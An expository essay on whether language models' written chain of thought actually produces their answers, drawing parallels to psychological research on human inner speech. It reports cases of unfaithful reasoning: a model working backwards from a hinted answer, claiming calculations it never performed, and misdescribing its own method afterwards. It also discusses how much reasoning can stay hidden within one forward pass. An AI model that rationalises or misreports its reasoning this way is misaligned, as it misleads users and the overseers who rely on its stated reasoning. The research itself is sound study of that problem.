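# Does a language model's written reasoning produce its answers? Tests modelled on research into human inner speech

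## What written reasoning and inner speech are, and what it means for them to do the work

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call the text between the question and the final answer the chain of thought, or the written reasoning. People do something that looks similar when they talk silently to themselves about a problem, which psychologists call inner speech. In both cases, the words may produce the answer, or they may accompany some other process that produces it. Psychologists have tried for decades to find out which is true of inner speech, for instance by blocking it or by studying people who report having none. Researchers use much the same experimental design when they delete or alter a model's written reasoning.

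One common way to multiply 47 by 36 without paper is to work out 47 × 30, which is 1410, and 47 × 6, which is 282, then add them to get 1692. This requires remembering 1410 while working out 282, and one way to do that is to repeat the number silently. According to *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance*, people adding up long columns do this with their running totals. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, count mental arithmetic among the activities that short-term memory stores support. But a person could also picture the digits, and would then need no words before reaching the answer.

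The philosopher Wade Munroe thinks inner speech can be part of the reasoning itself. According to his argument, as described in *Inner Speech* (2023), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, short-term memory holds only the sound of a word such as "six", so a person doing a sum has to interpret that sound as the number six to continue. The argument assumes that short-term memory stores only sensory material. Even if it does, a pictured 6 would seem to work as well as a spoken one, so the argument shows at most that the person needs some sign for the number.

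### How a model gets from question to answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words or parts of words. Llama 3 treats a whole number of up to three digits as one token (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026, *Close enough?*), whereas the Qwen models treat each digit as a separate token. To produce a token, a model runs its input once through all its layers, which is called a forward pass. The new token is then added to the input for the next pass. So a Qwen model that answers 47 × 36 without writing any working first still needs four passes, one for each digit of 1692, and it has to write the leading 1 before it has written anything about the units.

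Small models can sometimes multiply without writing out the steps. Bolton and colleagues gave five of them all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, each written as a bare multiplication ending in an equals sign, and allowed at most ten new tokens, which leaves little room for steps. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right. Qwen3.5-2B got two thirds right on a set that also included one-digit factors. Over the whole test, which went up to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers, its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average.

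Larger models can do harder arithmetic without writing out steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked models to multiply 1,000 pairs of four-digit numbers and reply with only the answer. Gemini 3 Flash got 96.0% right, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8% and GLM-4.7 31.5%. They report that the frontier models of the time could not multiply two five-digit numbers without writing out steps.

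Writing out steps changes the situation because written tokens become input. Once 1410 is in the text, every later forward pass can read it, so the model has no need to carry the number in any other way. An example in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows what can follow from a slip. Qwen3-8B worked out 62 × 79 in a prescribed long-multiplication layout. Its partial products, 558 and 4340, were right, but it added them to 4858 instead of 4898, and it gave 4858 as its final answer. The answer went along with the text. (Whether the same model would have reached 4898 with no text at all, the example can't tell us.)

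In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which gives models worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that telling a model to think step by step could be enough, without worked examples.

Developers have since trained this habit into models. A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, is a language model trained to write long reasoning before it answers. Much of this training rewards the model when its final answer is right. This favours text that helps the model reach right answers, but it doesn't directly reward text that accurately describes how the model reached them.

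### Inner speech, speech aloud and thinking aloud

*Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) defines the term as "the subjective experience of language in the absence of overt and audible articulation", but calls this definition simplistic because the experiences vary so much. The behaviourist John B. Watson took inner speech to be ordinary speech that had faded to a whisper and then to silence. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that speech changes as it goes inward, losing much of its syntax and coming to resemble notes, because the thinker already knows the topic. A single word such as "interview" may then stand for an appointment and all the worry about it. Fernyhough later distinguished this condensed inner speech from an expanded form that keeps the sound and turn-taking of conversation, and proposed that people move to the expanded form under stress or when a task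 is hard.

People can still say words silently at the same pace as aloud. In the three counting experiments of *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, people who counted fast aloud also counted fast silently (the correlation was above 0.85 each time). But their pupils, which widen with arousal, consistently responded less to silent counting than to counting aloud.

Talking to oneself audibly is private speech, and it is common in young children. Thinking aloud is different again, because it is a research method: an experimenter asks people to voice whatever is on their minds as they work. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that such reports are good evidence so long as people only voice what they are attending to anyway. Asking people for their reasons is riskier. The reasons may never have been in attention, and then people infer them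 instead of remembering them. A meta-analysis of 94 studies, which *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* summarises, found that plain thinking aloud left performance unchanged on average, while a demand for explanations improved it. (There are signs that this depends on the task.)

Asking people to put their thinking into words can change that thinking. Similarly, a model that writes out steps may be running a different computation from the one it runs when it answers immediately, rather than the same computation with a commentary added.

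Written reasoning, like thinking aloud, leaves a record, and inner speech does not. Experimenters can delete a model's written reasoning, but they can only block inner speech indirectly, by having people repeat a word during the task (articulatory suppression), and they can't be sure it worked. The definition of inner speech also includes experience, while the definition of written reasoning doesn't assume that the model experiences anything.

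### Four claims about the reasoning

"The reasoning does the work" can mean at least four things, and arguments about chain of thought often slide from one to another.

- The reasoning is necessary: without it, the model would not reach the same answer.
- The reasoning, or some piece of it, is sufficient: that piece alone fixes the answer, whatever the model writes afterwards.
- The reasoning is used: when the text is there, the answer depends on it.
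- The reasoning is faithful: it correctly reports what led to the answer.

The literature does not use these words consistently. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call reasoning necessary if perturbing it changes the answer, which is the claim that the model uses it. Their notion of sufficiency is close to the one above, and they state it in terms of information. Write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the reasoning and *A* for the answer. The reasoning is sufficient when

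$$H(A \mid C) \text{ is low,}$$

where *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read the reasoning. A text that ends in "1410 + 282" leaves almost none. A text that only proposes to break the problem into easier parts leaves nearly all of it. They also want reasoning to be complete, meaning that

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0,$$

or in words, that the prompt holds no further information about the answer for someone who has read the reasoning. A hint in the prompt that moves the answer and never turns up in the text breaks this condition. Low entropy shows only that the text could determine the answer. The model may have got there straight from the prompt, which is why Jia and colleagues treat the properties as logically independent.

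Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. For example, a model might give 1692 when it has to answer at once. We then let it write its steps, but we change the first partial product from 1410 to 1510. If it answers 1792, it used the text, although it could have answered without it.

Or suppose a model fails on a five-digit product unless it writes down the partial products. The text is necessary, but it may not show how the model calculated each partial product. That omission is probably harmless. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that faithful reasoning need not describe every internal computation, only the factors that matter causally and how they relate. Their example involves a more serious omission. A right triangle has legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, so its hypotenuse is 13 cm and its perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt includes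 the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy it into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the figure came from. Even if its earlier steps were genuine, the account would leave out what determined the answer.

Barez and colleagues also describe the reverse of the Qwen3-8B slip. A model writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and gets the right perimeter. Using the written value would have given 33. Some computation outside the text must have supplied the 13, so at that step the model did not use the 16 it had written.

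An answer can stay the same after a step is removed even if the model used that step. Someone might work out 47 × 36 as 1410 + 282 and then again as 1880 − 188, and if either line were crossed out, the other would still give 1692. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) makes this point about its own step-removal test and gives a bound: if a model reasons by *k* redundant routes, removing a step should change the answer at most 1/*k* of the time. A changed answer is therefore better evidence that the model used a step than an unchanged answer is that it didn't.

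Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to test, partly because researchers disagree about what it requires. *SIFT* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful if the computation it describes caused the answer. A model could meet that standard while ignoring its text, if it multiplied internally exactly as the text describes. Barez and colleagues would call the same text unfaithful, because they require each step to affect the answer. If replacing a step with its negation doesn't change the answer, they consider the step irrelevant. The looser standard fits the ordinary idea of a true report, and it separates whether the text is faithful from whether the model uses it. Under either standard, as *SIFT* notes, nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers approximate it, for instance by planting a decisive hint and checking whether the text mentions it.

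*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly on questions where the model already leaned strongly towards one answer. Unfaithful reasoning was more likely where the model's leaning was weak, and unnecessary and unfaithful reasoning occurred largely on different questions. These results give a reason to distrust the approach of some researchers, who have treated reasoning as suspect whenever the model gives the same answer without it.

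### Computing an answer and justifying one

A pupil copies the answer 1692 from a neighbour, then fills in the intermediate steps 1410 and 282 to satisfy the teacher. The steps are correct, but they did not produce the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for models, between chain of thought as computation and as rationalisation. Another common name for rationalisation of this kind is post-hoc reasoning, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) defines as reasoning that comes after the model has determined its answer.

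Both kinds can occur in one model. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem called for the square root of 0.64, they found activity representing the intermediate step, the square root of 64, as the text implied. When a problem called for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they could find no trace of one. Given a hint about the final answer, the model sometimes worked backwards. In the example that Barez and colleagues retell, the hint was 4, and the model wrote 0.8 for the cosine because 0.8 would lead to 4.

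Explanations that a model gives afterwards, when somebody asks for them, are different from the reasoning it writes before answering. To add 36 and 59, Claude ran two paths in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and one working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described carrying the 1. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, report that Google's Gemini, describing how it had written a poem about elephants, claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. They attribute this to mimicry of the way people describe writing.

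Barez and colleagues count the addition case as evidence against chains of thought, but I think they move too quickly from one kind of text to another. Claude described the carrying only after it had the answer, so the description could not have helped produce it. Written reasoning comes before the answer and could help. Ericsson and Simon similarly distinguished between people voicing a thought as they have it and explaining it later.

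Post-hoc reasoning can still change an answer. A pupil who copies a neighbour's answer and then fills in the partial products may find that the neighbour was wrong. Similarly, a model might settle on an answer early and then change it because of something it writes, so an early answer does not by itself show that the text had no influence.

### The problems and the models

Most of the experiments use a few public sets of problems. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) observes that these mix language understanding and planning with arithmetic. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice questions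 in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. The format matters when a model has to answer without reasoning, because blind guessing is right a quarter of the time on GPQA but almost never on AIME.

Most intervention studies use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The experimenter needs the full reasoning text, usually with the freedom to rewrite it, and often the activations, which are the numbers inside the model's layers during a forward pass. Companies that sell access to closed models restrict both the text and the activations. Some also prevent experimenters from writing the start of a model's reply. Baherwani and colleagues used this method to stop other models from writing out steps, but could not use it with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. Some models reason in writing even when told to answer immediately, and discarding those runs can leave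 an easier set of problems and inflate the score. Because of these restrictions, much of the evidence comes from models such as Qwen3-8B, which are far smaller than the ones most people use.

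## Theories of why words might be needed

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several functions for inner speech, and they disagree about which tasks people would do worse without it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and there is also a mathematical theory of how many steps in a row a transformer can carry out before it has to write something down.

### Rehearsal in the phonological loop

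In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that working memory, which keeps information available during a task, has several parts. A central executive manages attention, one store holds visual and spatial material, and a phonological loop holds words and speech sounds. According to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's review, *Inner Speech*, the loop has a store that loses its contents within a second or two and a rehearsal process that refreshes them. Rehearsal uses the processes that plan speech, so it is either inner speech or something very similar.

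The mistakes people make support this account. They remember fewer words from a list if the words take longer to say, and they confuse words that sound alike. They make the same kind of mistake with visual material they have rehearsed in words. If the theory is right, blocking rehearsal should make people forget verbal items but mostly spare their memory for spatial patterns. It should also disrupt mental arithmetic when someone keeps a number such as 1410 in mind by repeating it.

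That disruption would not show that people calculate in words, because a person who forgets 1410 while working out 47 × 6 will get the wrong total even if the multiplication involved no words. People can also hold a word in mind without rehearsing it. Children may be able to hold speech sounds in memory as early as 18 months, but they generally begin to rehearse at around seven. So the store seems to work for years without rehearsal, though it presumably holds less.

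### Speech that comes to guide action

Vygotsky wanted to explain how children acquire inner speech. An adult might help a child with a puzzle by talking the child through it. Later, when doing a puzzle alone, the child uses similar words to direct themselves, at first aloud and eventually silently.

Private speech varies with the difficulty of a task, as this account implies. In one study that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe, children did the Tower of London, a planning puzzle in which players move rings between poles to match a pattern. Children who talked themselves through the puzzle more also tended to confuse similar-sounding words more in a memory test, which suggests that planning and memory rely on the same verbal coding. But private speech is an imperfect measure of inner speech, since a silent child may be using inner speech all the time and a talkative one may not yet have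 turned speech inward.

Some critics object that the phonological loop works before private speech appears, so inner speech cannot have grown out of private speech. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough concede that children can have words in mind without first going through a stage of private speech, but reply that Vygotsky's theory is about what children learn to do with those words. If language is a tool that improves abilities children already have, it should help most with planning and hard tasks, but those tasks need not be impossible without it.

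Fernyhough and Borghi (2023), in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, also ask how people can inform themselves of something with a sentence they produced themselves. They answer that language does more than transmit information. Telling a driver to slow down can work even if the driver knows the speed, and telling oneself might work in the same way. This explanation is plausible for commands and encouragement but less helpful for arithmetic, where the words would have to contribute to the result.

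### A medium of thought or a tool for communication

Plato described thinking as a conversation of the soul with itself, and some philosophers still hold that at least some thinking consists of using sentences. José Luis Bermúdez argues that people need language to think about their own thoughts. To check whether one belief supports another, a person has to hold both in a form they can inspect, and sentences provide one. Langland-Hassan notes in his overview, also called *Inner Speech*, that some theorists consider this ability the deepest difference between human minds and those of animals without language. Animals solve many problems, so the claim that thought needs language is most credible for particular kinds of thought, such as reflecting on an argument.

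Jerry Fodor held that people think in a mental language distinct from English or any other natural language. On that view, a sentence in inner speech may only express a thought that the person already has. Defenders of the medium view reply that Fodor then faces the same problem, since he has to explain how sentences in the mental language come about. Edouard Machery also questions the medium view. He argues that introspection doesn't reveal what thoughts are made of, so noticing words in our heads is poor evidence that we think in them.

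Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) defend the opposite view in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They point out that the brain areas that process language respond little when people do arithmetic or logic, and that some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still reason. They also argue that languages have features expected of an efficient code for communication, such as the tendency for common words to be short.

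The second argument seems weaker than the first, because something can be well suited to communication and still be useful for thinking. A follower of Vygotsky could answer the first by replying that an adult who multiplies without words probably learned the method from someone who explained it in words, so language might be necessary for learning a skill but not for using it later. The communication view says only that language is "primarily" for communication, so it is compatible with the phonological loop. It predicts that blocking an adult's inner speech should leave most reasoning intact, except where the person has to remember verbal material.

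### Why a transformer might have to write

Fernyhough and Borghi's puzzle has a fairly simple answer for a transformer. Writing a token sends a result to a part of the computation it could not otherwise reach.

A transformer processes text in a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a new set of numbers for every token, using what the layer below computed for that token and for the tokens before it. The model can use a result from layer 20 at layer 21, but not at layer 5. However, each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) notes that these written tokens are the only route from later layers back to earlier ones.

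A model with *L* layers can pass a result through at most *L* layers in a row before it writes a token. If it writes *T* tokens and then answers, the limit rises to roughly *L* × (*T* + 1). A longer prompt lets the model do more calculations side by side, but each one is still limited to *L* layers in a row.

To turn this into theorems, researchers compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from its input to its output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. The circuits' size may grow polynomially with the input's length, and their gates can compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote over any number of inputs. The class NC¹, which includes all of TC⁰, limits gates to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. It is widely conjectured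 that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ doesn't, and most of the results below depend on this or a similar conjecture.

Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked what written steps add. Let *n* be the length of the input, *t*(*n*) the number of tokens the model may write before answering, and CoT(*t*(*n*)) the problems that some transformer can solve with that many. They proved that

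$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

The left side means that whatever a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can do in *t*(*n*) steps, some transformer can do by writing about that many tokens. The right side sets an upper limit, which is that a machine with memory proportional to *t*(*n*) + log *n* can solve any problem that such a transformer can. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a device that reads symbols one by one and moves among a fixed number of states. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

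These proofs assume that the model computes with numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. The left side also requires small changes to the standard architecture and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that use fixed precision and round after every operation, which is closer to how real models run. Without written steps, such a transformer is weaker still, and on long enough inputs it can't tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. With *T* written steps, though, it can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. In the proof, the model writes the value of one gate per token, looking up the values of the gates that feed into it. Each written value resets the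 depth count to zero. Unrealistically, the result allows different weights for each input length, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all lengths.

If the extra tokens helped only by giving the model more computation, a row of dots might work as well as written reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with polynomially many blank tokens can solve all the problems in TC⁰ and no others. So filler text could help with work that a model can do in parallel, but it can't add more steps in sequence. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) showed that similar results hold across different types of attention and model widths.

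### Following a ball through a series of swaps

Suppose five identical cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups two at a time, and the model has to give the ball's final position.

| Positions swapped | 1 and 3 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball afterwards | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Each step is easy for a model that writes the bottom row, because each number depends only on the previous number and the next swap. More swaps make the row longer but don't make the individual steps harder.

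A model that answers at once has to get from the list of swaps to 5 without writing the numbers in between. If it followed the ball one swap at a time, it would need at least one layer per swap. Combining the swaps first is quicker. The third and fourth together move whatever is in position 3 to position 1, whatever is in 1 to 4, and whatever is in 4 to 3. The model can work this out without knowing where the ball is, and can work out the other pairs at the same time. It then combines the pairs into fours, and so on. Six swaps take three rounds of combining, and a thousand take ten.

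Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on problems of this kind and examined their internal activations. The models consistently learned to combine moves in groups. Some also used a shortcut, working out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even and ruling out the arrangements that didn't fit. The researchers found no evidence that any model followed the moves one by one. So a model that gives the same answer with and without written reasoning may reach it by different methods.

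The difficulty of the shell game depends on the number of cups. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, proved that with five or more identical cups, deciding whether a video ends with every cup back in its original place is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If the conjecture about TC⁰ is right, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it for videos of every length without intermediate steps. Following a single ball is no easier in this sense, because a model could follow one ball from each of the five starting positions in parallel and so recover the whole arrangement. But the proof doesn't cover the usual three-cup game, which a fixed-depth circuit can solve. With two cups, the model only has to work out whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

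### What the theorems leave open

The theorems about fixed depth concern inputs that can grow without limit, but real questions have a particular length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated that 32 layers are enough to simulate a finite automaton on inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers on inputs of up to about 440,000. In theory, a large model could therefore follow a long series of swaps without writing anything.

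Training would not necessarily produce such a model. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects without written steps. On inputs of up to 128 rearrangements, two-layer models kept track of about 8, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. The eight-layer models did better than the calculation for 32 layers guarantees, so that guarantee is not an upper limit. A fixed-depth method does exist for a different set of operations, but the models failed to learn all of it and were right only a quarter of the time on the longest inputs.

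The theorems may also be about rare cases. Even if no fixed-depth circuit can get every instance of a problem right, a model might still get 99% of them right. He and colleagues therefore consider the best average accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on a task, which they call its ceiling. They prove that if a transformer's written reasoning is replaced with text that doesn't depend on what it wrote, its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained. For long series of rearrangements of the kind they used, the ceiling is close to the 1 in 60 expected from guessing, though this too relies on the conjecture.

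This result is stronger than the earlier ones because it applies to every trained transformer, not only to one that somebody could construct. But using it requires knowing the ceiling, which nobody knows for AIME or MATH-500. A competition problem that looks like a long chain of steps may still have a shortcut. We also can't use a theorem about necessity to determine whether a model uses its text on an easy problem. He and colleagues also point out that their results don't require the text to be faithful or even readable. A model that wrote a private code word for each cup would satisfy the theorems as well as one that wrote the numbers.

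A model can also do a substantial amount of computation between one token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the longest sequence of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that Google's Gemma 3 models can perform in that interval. The bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. These figures overstate how much reasoning could fit in, since many of the steps are spent adding up long lists of numbers, and a model may not use all the steps productively.

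This depth has changed slowly. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that it mostly follows the number of layers in open-weight models. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The argument would no longer hold for a model that fed its internal activations back into its lower layers without turning them into words, because it could carry out a long series of steps without writing any of them.

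### Predictions for four kinds of task

None of these theorists made predictions for exactly the tasks below, so the table involves some interpretation. Each entry shows how important words are expected to be, where "words" means inner speech for people and written reasoning for models.

| Task | Phonological loop | Vygotsky's account | Language as medium | Language as communication tool | Serial depth in transformers |
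|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding items in memory | High for verbal items, low for spatial ones | Moderate, as a strategy | Unclear | Low, except for verbal items | Low if the items are in the prompt |
| Serial calculation | High if the person rehearses interim results | Higher as the task gets harder | High if the steps are sentences | Low | High once the steps exceed what one pass can do |
| Recall of a fact | Low | Low | Low for retrieving it, higher for reflecting on it | Low | Low for a single fact |
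| Visual judgment | Low unless the person names what they see | Low unless the task needs planning | Low | Low | Low unless the model has to track many changes |

People and models should differ most on the first task. A person who stops rehearsing a phone number may lose it within seconds, but a number in a model's prompt remains available to it. If a model repeated a list poorly without written reasoning, a lack of depth would probably not be the cause.

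Recall can become serial when one fact depends on another. To name the capital of the country where an author was born, a model must first find the country. Two look-ups may well fit into one forward pass, but a chain of twenty might not.

In visual tasks, a model may also fail to see what it needs to reason about. In early 2026, Liu and Lee tested models on videos of three identical cups being swapped five times, and all the models scored close to chance. Gemini 3 Pro wrote out orderly lists of swaps, but often misidentified which cups had moved or included swaps that never happened. Liu and Lee then trained another model, Molmo2, to write down the path of the tracked object before answering, and its accuracy rose above 90%. Five swaps of three cups are far too few for the depth theorems to require writing, so the improvement must have had another cause. Perhaps writing down the positions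 made the model use what it could already see.

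## Experiments that block inner speech in people

Psychologists usually block inner speech with articulatory suppression, for instance by having people repeat "ba" while they do a sum. If people then do worse at the sum, perhaps they normally do part of it in words. This is called a dual-task design because people do a second task alongside the main one.

Saying "ba" to a beat takes some attention, so it could make people worse at the main task even if that task doesn't need words. Careful experimenters therefore add a condition in which the second task is about as demanding but needs no language, such as tapping a foot.

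### Three conditions and a metronome

Gaillard, Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2012), in *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge*, used this design with 57 students. The students first pressed keys to follow a dot that jumped among four positions on a screen. Nobody told them that the dot repeated a sequence of twelve positions, but they got faster with practice and slowed by about 66 milliseconds when the experimenters changed the sequence, so they had learned something about the original. The experimenters then asked them to produce that original sequence from memory, and then one as unlike it as possible.

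During this second part, all the students heard a metronome. A third said "ba" on each beat, a third tapped a foot on each beat, and a third did neither. Saying "ba" specifically impaired students' attempts to avoid the old sequence. Those students could still recognise fragments of the sequence, which suggests that they had kept the knowledge but lost some control over it. Each group had only 19 students, so the result needs some caution, but the design addresses the most obvious objection.

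Some invented numbers show what the tapping condition contributes. Suppose that a page of sums takes 60 seconds with no second task, 66 seconds with tapping and 78 seconds with "ba". Suppression seems to cost 18 seconds, but tapping alone costs 6, so only 12 seconds are left for language to explain. With *T* for the time taken,

$$(T_{\text{verbal}} - T_{\text{alone}}) - (T_{\text{tapping}} - T_{\text{alone}}) = T_{\text{verbal}} - T_{\text{tapping}}.$$

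The time without a second task cancels out, so an experimenter could calculate the selective effect without the undisturbed condition, but not without the tapping. The undisturbed condition is still useful because it shows whether tapping slows people down. If tapping doesn't slow them down, it may be easier than saying "ba", and the extra effort of saying "ba" may account for the 12 seconds.

Experimenters can also compare two main tasks. If suppression slows work on one kind of list but not on a similar kind, general distraction becomes a less likely explanation. It remains possible if the first kind is harder, because any distraction may impair performance more on hard tasks. The best experiments vary both the main task and the second task.

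### Adding, subtracting and remembering which comes next

If someone alternately adds 3 to and subtracts 3 from the numbers 47, 62, 35 and 81, the answers are 50, 59, 38 and 78. The arithmetic is easy, but the person also has to remember which operation comes next, because it isn't written on the page.

Baddeley, Chincotta and Adlam (2001), in *Working memory and the control of action*, ran seven experiments with arithmetic lists that alternated between addition and subtraction. People took longer over these than over lists with a single operation. Second tasks that demanded a lot of attention impaired performance on both kinds of list. Reciting the days or months, or repeating a word such as "the" (articulatory suppression), mainly impaired performance on the alternating lists.

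Both kinds of list consist of simple additions and subtractions. If people had been doing the arithmetic itself in words, suppression should have slowed the single-operation lists considerably too. It seems that the words were mostly helping people to remember what to do next. (These sums leave little to carry in memory. Multiplying 47 by 36 is another matter.)

Emerson and Miyake tested this explanation more directly in *The role of inner speech in task switching* (2003). According to a later paper on the same task, people worked through lists on paper while an experimenter timed them with a stopwatch. Some lists used a plus or minus sign, or a colour, to show which operation to do next, and others had no cue. For the verbal second task, people said "a-b-c" repeatedly.

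In the first of Emerson and Miyake's four experiments, suppression greatly increased the extra time that alternating took. They then varied the type of cue, the difficulty of the tasks and the number of tasks that people switched between. Only the type of cue changed the size of the suppression effect, which was largest with no cue and smaller with plus and minus signs than with colours. This makes sense, since people have to remember what a colour stands for but already know that a minus sign means "subtract". Emerson and Miyake concluded that people use inner speech to cue themselves by recalling the name of the next task.

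Suppressing inner speech did not disrupt task switching any more when the tasks were harder, although Vygotsky's account suggests it would. This is only weak evidence against his account, because the tasks may have been made harder in the wrong way. Harder arithmetic, for example, doesn't make it harder to remember which task comes next.

Other experimenters have found the same effect of cues. In *Effect of articulatory suppression on task-switching performance* (2004), switching between tasks impaired performance more under suppression than with tapping or no second task, but only when there were no cues.

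### Changing tasks or keeping the plan in mind

When people switch between two tasks on every item, the extra time they take could come from changing tasks or from keeping a plan in mind throughout the list. Experimenters separate these two causes by using the order AABB, in which every other item repeats the previous task. The *mixing cost* is the extra time people take on a repeated task in such a list compared with the same task in a list of its own. The *switch cost* is the further time they take when the task has just changed.

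*Inner Speech sustains Predictable Task Switching* (Laurent, Millot and colleagues, 2016) reports that participants took 2,167 milliseconds per answer on single-task lists. On AABB lists, they took 2,498 milliseconds when the task repeated and 2,662 when it changed. The mixing cost was therefore 331 milliseconds and the switch cost was 164.

Suppression seems to act mainly on the first of these. Saeki and Saito (2004) had people make decisions about letters and numbers in AABB order, and found that suppression led to slower answers and more errors than foot tapping did, whether the task repeated or changed. *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations* (Kray, Gaspard and colleagues, 2013) summarizes earlier studies, most of which found larger mixing costs under suppression but not larger switch costs. People seem to use inner speech to keep track of the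 plan, including when the plan is to repeat the same task. The common description of this research, that inner speech helps people switch tasks, is therefore a little misleading.

Laurent and colleagues tried to observe inner speech without blocking it. They put electrodes over the muscles of the larynx, which can show slight activity when people speak silently, and had 32 students add and subtract 3. Activity rose when the students alternated between the two, and it rose about twice as much without plus and minus signs (2.20 millivolt-milliseconds) as with them (1.07), which agrees with the suppression experiments. In a second experiment, with 23 students and AABB lists, the signs made no difference, but activity rose more with the mixing cost than with the switch cost.

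There is a problem with this measure. It adds up muscle activity over the whole time a person takes to answer, so a slower answer gives a larger total even if the muscles are no more active. In the second experiment, the totals were 10.0, 11.6 and 11.9 for single, repeated and changed tasks. Dividing these by the average times gives about 4.6, 4.6 and 4.5 microvolts. The larynx was not working harder in the difficult conditions, just working for longer. That could still mean more inner speech, since saying more words takes more time, but it could also mean that the students were slower for some other reason while their muscles stayed at the same level. (The paper also reports an instruction to avoid covert speech, which would defeat the purpose. It is probably a slip for "overt".)

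Experimenters can also add speech instead of blocking it. Kray and colleagues had 89 children sort pictures by what they showed or by colour, switching tasks every two pictures. The children said the name of the next task ("picture" or "color") aloud before each item in one condition and stayed silent in the other. Naming the task reduced the mixing cost, but only among children who had done the silent condition first. Kray and colleagues take this to mean that children need practice before they can benefit from naming. But those children were doing the switching task for the second time when they began naming, so some of their improvement may have been ordinary practice. For the children who named first, practice would then have improved their performance in the silent condition and hidden any benefit of naming.

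Suppression also affects other tasks that require people to control their actions. Gaillard and colleagues describe a study by Dunbar and Sussman in which people sorted cards by a rule that changed. People stuck to the old rule more often at the first change if they were repeating words, but not if they were listening for tones. Gaillard and colleagues also describe a study in which Tullett and Inzlicht asked people to respond to some signals and hold back on others. People responded wrongly more often while repeating "computer" than while drawing circles with their weaker hand.

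Not every task like this shows the effect. In *Maintaining task set against distraction*, people prepared one task, did a different one, and then went back to finish the first. Suppression did not affect their performance, although they had to keep the first task in mind throughout. Perhaps remembering one intention without words is easier than keeping one's place in an alternating series.

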